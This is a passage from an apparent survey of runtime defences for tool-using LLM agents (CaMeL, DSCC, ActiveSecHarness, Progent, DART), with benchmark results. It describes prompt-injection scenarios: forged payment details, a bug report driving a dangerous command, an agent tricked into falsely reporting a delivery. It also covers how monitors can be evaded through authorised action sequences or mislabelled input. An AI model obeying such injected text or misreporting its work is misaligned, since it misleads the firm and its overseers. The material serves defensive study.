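*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that decides the steps of a task in advance, using only trusted input. An interpreter then carries them out. Each value has a tag that records where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these tags at every tool call. In effect, CaMeL turns each request into a small fixed program, which brings the agent closer to what Clark and Wilson assumed in 1987. CaMeL is a poor fit for tasks where the next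 step depends on what an email says.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (units of text a model processes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Its developers also demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways information could leak despite the tags.

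### Checking the tools before the run starts

DSCC, or Dynamic Security Control Compositor, makes its first decision before the agent has done anything. Chris Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, have the agent request its whole set of tools at the start of a session. Each tool comes with a policy that records how sensitive its data may be, whether it can send data outside, where and for how long it may run, and which security controls apply to it. The algorithm combines the policies in four steps:

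1. It rejects a set if two policies contradict each other, for instance if one keeps data inside and another allows work on the public internet.
2. For each security control, it takes the strictest setting that any tool declares, in the order Allow < Restrict < Deny.
3. It takes the highest sensitivity level of any tool, keeps any ban on sending data outside, and keeps only the network zones that all the tools share. It rejects the set if no zone is left, or if a tool that sends data outside would be in a session with a ban or with data at the Confidential level or above.
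4. It rejects the set if a control on crossing the organisation's boundary is at Deny while the set includes data above the Public level and a tool that sends data outside.

The session also gets the shortest time limit of any of its tools. Every operation takes a maximum, a minimum or an intersection, so adding a tool either tightens the rules or leaves them unchanged.

DSCC has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. Taint mode drops this requirement, so a tool for public data may process confidential data as long as the result stays confidential. Schneider and colleagues ran both modes on all combinations in a catalogue of 32 tools under 16 policies:

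| Combinations | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs of policies | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| 560 triples of policies | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| 4,960 triples of tools | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

These percentages mostly reflect how the catalogue spreads its policies over the four sensitivity levels. Clearance mode never lets tools from different levels work together, so it permits only the 25 of 120 pairs that fall within a level: 15 Confidential, 6 Internal, 3 Public and 1 Restricted. If a firm put more policies at one level, the percentage blocked would drop, although the tools would be no safer. The percentages are not detection rates, because nobody labelled the combinations as harmful or harmless.

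In either mode, the email tool can't work with a tool under any other policy, because it combines internal data with outside recipients. So the purchasing agent, which needs both client files and outgoing mail, would never start. Schneider and colleagues suggest dividing blocked work into shorter sessions. They argue that blocking too much is better than blocking too little, because the firm can see a blocked session and correct the policy but can't take back a leak.

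The first phase also ignores order. Asking for a price list and then reading a client's file is harmless, but DSCC rejects the set because the agent could take the same actions in reverse order. A second phase tracks the data during the run. In one example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employees' salaries. When it tries to upload a file to an outside service, the monitor ends the session. Schneider and colleagues illustrated this phase with three such scenarios and did not measure its error rate.

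### A ledger for shared files

A label on one session doesn't help when another agent picks up the data from a file. Hegelich and colleagues address this in ActiveSecHarness, a monitor for coding agents that use a shell, files and the network. Each label has two parts:

- **Trust:** Trusted, Sanitized, Derived or Untrusted, from least to most restrictive.
- **Sensitivity:** Public or Sensitive.

An agent labelled Untrusted may only inspect local files. An agent labelled Derived may also edit files in its workspace and run tests that have no network access, but it may not run arbitrary commands or contact other computers. A Sensitive label forbids arbitrary commands and contact with other computers at any level of trust. Keeping trust and sensitivity separate prevents a mistake that is easy to make with a single label, which is to treat a file as no longer secret because it has become safer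 to process. For example, removing hidden characters from a file may make it safer, but any password in it is still secret.

The monitor also keeps a ledger of file labels. When agent A writes to file f, the file's label becomes ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(A). When agent B reads the file, B's label becomes ℓ(B) ⊔ ℓ(f). This would have stopped the payment to the forged bank account, because the agent that opened the message would have become Untrusted, and so would its notes and the agent that read them before paying. The same method works for a database. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, everything a tool writes to storage gets the combined label of the call and all the stored data that the tool may have read.

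Hegelich and colleagues' test of a Conseca-style policy on 12 attacks was part of a larger comparison, which also covered 12 harmless jobs and two other sets of rules:

| Rules | Attacks stopped | Harmless jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly written Conseca-style policy that checks each call alone | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| A single flag, set after the agent reads anything untrusted or sensitive | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
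| Two-part labels with the ledger | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The single flag refused 83.3% of the harmless jobs because ten of them began with outside input, such as a bug report, after which the agent could not edit code or run tests. The ledger made no mistakes, and its bookkeeping took about 24 microseconds per step in runs of up to 50 steps.

Twelve cases of each kind can't show that mistakes are rare. Zero errors in 12 randomly sampled cases would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 26% (95% confidence interval), and these cases weren't randomly sampled, since the people who built the defence wrote them. The test fed the monitor prepared calls, so no agent was improvising.

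The comparison also overstates the ledger's contribution. Careful inspection of a single file would have caught two of the four attacks that the task policy missed, one that depended on a booby-trapped archive and one that depended on a program disguised as an ordinary file. Only the other two clearly needed a record of earlier steps. In one, a bug report led to a dangerous command, and in the other, a secret passed between two agents.

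### How labels build up, and who may lower them

In ActiveSecHarness, the trust label can rise at most three times and the sensitivity label once. After at most four rises, the session has the most restrictive label and keeps it unless someone lowers it. The longer an agent works, the more likely it is to reach that point. The employee who asked for laptops by Friday would see the agent start well and then be unable to place the order.

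Endorsement or declassification can lift these restrictions, but the monitor's guarantee then depends on that step. In the harmless jobs above, the agent could continue after reading a bug report because the harness changed the session from Untrusted to Derived once the agent had written a structured summary of the report. But a summary can repeat a hostile instruction. Hegelich and colleagues limit this danger by denying the agent network access and arbitrary commands at the Derived level, though it can still edit code that somebody may later run elsewhere. Louck's memory system, by contrast, keeps anything derived from an untrusted source untrusted.

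In Microsoft's example policy for posting to a chat channel, an agent in a Trusted session may post even if some members aren't authorised to read the content. If the session isn't Trusted, the monitor checks the member list and asks a person when any member lacks permission. The policy therefore prevents disclosures triggered by an attacker's text, but not those caused by the agent's own mistakes. Under a similar policy for mail, a purchasing agent that had read only the client's file and the employee's request would have a Trusted session and could tell a supplier about the $30,000.

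Asking a person more often would close this gap but add to approval fatigue. Microsoft's proposed dialogs would show the user exactly who is about to gain access to what, which is more useful than a general warning.

The first label on a piece of data matters just as much. Narisetty and colleagues point out that label systems usually trust whatever the user types, even though the user may have pasted in a stranger's text. They also note that FIDES, as deployed, treats unlabeled data as trusted. Microsoft worked with GitHub on labels that treat content from private GitHub projects as trusted. If an employee copied a supplier's message into a private project, the message would become trusted too.

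Adding labels to existing tools takes work as well. Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between an agent and outside tool servers, attaches labels to the results and checks each call. Someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function for the tool that passes labels on, and write or choose a policy for it. Support in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent is experimental and doesn't yet cover every tool.

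For some tasks, no good labelling is known. For example, an email that requests a meeting has to affect the calendar, and an invoice has to affect the payment. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem in this area, because nobody has a principled account of which of them can be made secure.

### Attackers who adapt

The security figures for FIDES and CaMeL come from a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues argued in June 2026 that this is weak evidence, since defences inside the model had also looked strong on fixed tests before adaptive attackers defeated most of them. A monitor that applies definite rules should be harder to beat, because persuasive text can't make it skip a rule. But an attacker can still look for a harmful sequence of actions that the rules allow, or for a flaw in whatever assigns the labels or writes the policy.

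They tested one system, Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules written by a language model. It doesn't track where data came from, so it isn't a label system. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly weak model, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
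| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, possibly because the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task. One of the three settings had no successful attacks even without a defence, so the security comparison depends on the other two.

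This is mildly encouraging, but it concerns one defence, one weak model and one kind of attack. The most important test for compositional harm is an attack that uses only authorised actions, and the researchers say this remains to be done.

### Monitors that learn from whole runs

Labels describe where data came from and who may see it, so they're of little use when a trusted user makes the harmful request, as in the patent example. That example involved no untrusted text and nothing left the machine, so a label system would have allowed every call. A monitor trained on examples of harmful runs could in principle detect that the requests were leading to harm.

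Wang and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, called DART, which reads the language model's internal activity. Let hᵢ be the list of numbers that represents the model's state before it receives the i-th piece of text, with h₀ the state at the start. The researchers compared how this state changes in harmful and harmless runs, and from the difference they calculated a direction u that indicates growing danger. The score after piece t adds up all the movement in that direction:

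Aₜ = Σᵢ (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ) · u = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u

Several small steps can therefore trigger the alarm together. Harmless runs also drift in this direction over time, so the researchers removed the most common kinds of drift from u. When the score crosses a threshold, DART adds a reminder that identifies the piece of text that contributed most to the score and tells the agent not to continue.

The intermediate states cancel out of the sum, so the score depends only on the first and latest states. Unlike a label, the score can fall again before reaching the threshold if the conversation returns to harmless topics.

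Wang and colleagues tested DART on six openly available models of modest size, using two benchmarks:

| | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Every request advances a harmful task | A few hostile passages in an ordinary run |
| Attacks detected | 100% | 60% to 85%, depending on the model |
| False alarms in harmless runs | 12% on average | None |
| Attacks that succeeded, without and with DART | 84% and 25% | 97% and 52% |
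| Harmless runs that the agent did not refuse, without and with DART | 93% and 85% | 97% and 97% |

DART flagged every attack on the first benchmark, but a quarter of them still succeeded because some models continued despite the reminder. Stopping the run at each alarm would prevent those attacks but would also end about one harmless run in eight. As in the AgentSpec comparison, "succeeded" means only that the agent's final reply was not a refusal.

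*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the history to change the agent's next action instead of raising an alarm. A trained component compresses the run so far into a short internal signal and adds it to the model before each action. On three small models, fewer than 8% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 20% to 34% for the strongest rival defence. The rate stayed below 7% on eight kinds of tools not in the training data. Like DART, this method needs access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

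A firm without that access can ask a second language model to judge the agent's actions. Hegelich and colleagues tried this with a very small model, which approved or blocked single calls. It blocked all 132 attacks, but also 118 of 120 harmless calls. They expect a leading model to do much better, so this result is weak evidence of what such judges can do now. Judges that consider future steps can be slow. Wang and colleagues rebuilt a design in which one model generates actions the agent might take next and a judge scores them. It added about 6.7 seconds per step, compared with 0.14 to 0.56 seconds for DART.

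A low error rate isn't a guarantee, particularly if an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained to resist hostile instructions. In a test with adaptive attacks on coding agents, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. For the cases its labels cover, a label rule gives the same answer on the hundredth attempt as on the first. A firm could therefore use labels for rules that must always hold, and a learned monitor to alert a person to runs that look wrong for other reasons.

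### Effects that labels leave out

Joining a label with itself gives the same label (ℓ ⊔ ℓ = ℓ). The session therefore has the same label after the seventh laptop order as after the first, and the monitor has nothing new to check. Deleting the last delivery note doesn't change the label either, because no data moves. A delivery record's label also doesn't normally show whether the agent requesting payment wrote the record.

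A monitor can store these facts alongside its labels. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could keep the history of actions and check further conditions against it. The purchasing firm would need a running total with atomic reservations, a count of readable copies and a record of who performed each step. Each protects only against the harm it was designed for, and the firm has to recognise that harm first.

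The trace must also contain the facts a monitor needs to apply its rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors on recorded runs from AgentDojo and from the study behind the patent example. Its main finding was that a monitor's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what its rules can express. If the log shows only that the agent deleted a file called "archive.zip", the monitor can't apply a rule about last copies, because the log doesn't show whether another copy existed.

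A monitor can also miss attacks carried out through text meant for people. CaMeL explicitly leaves out attacks that only change what the agent tells its user, and FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless unless the designer decides otherwise. A supplier's email could lead the purchasing agent to report falsely that the laptops have arrived. If the manager believes the report and approves the payment, the monitor will accept the approval as a valid endorsement.
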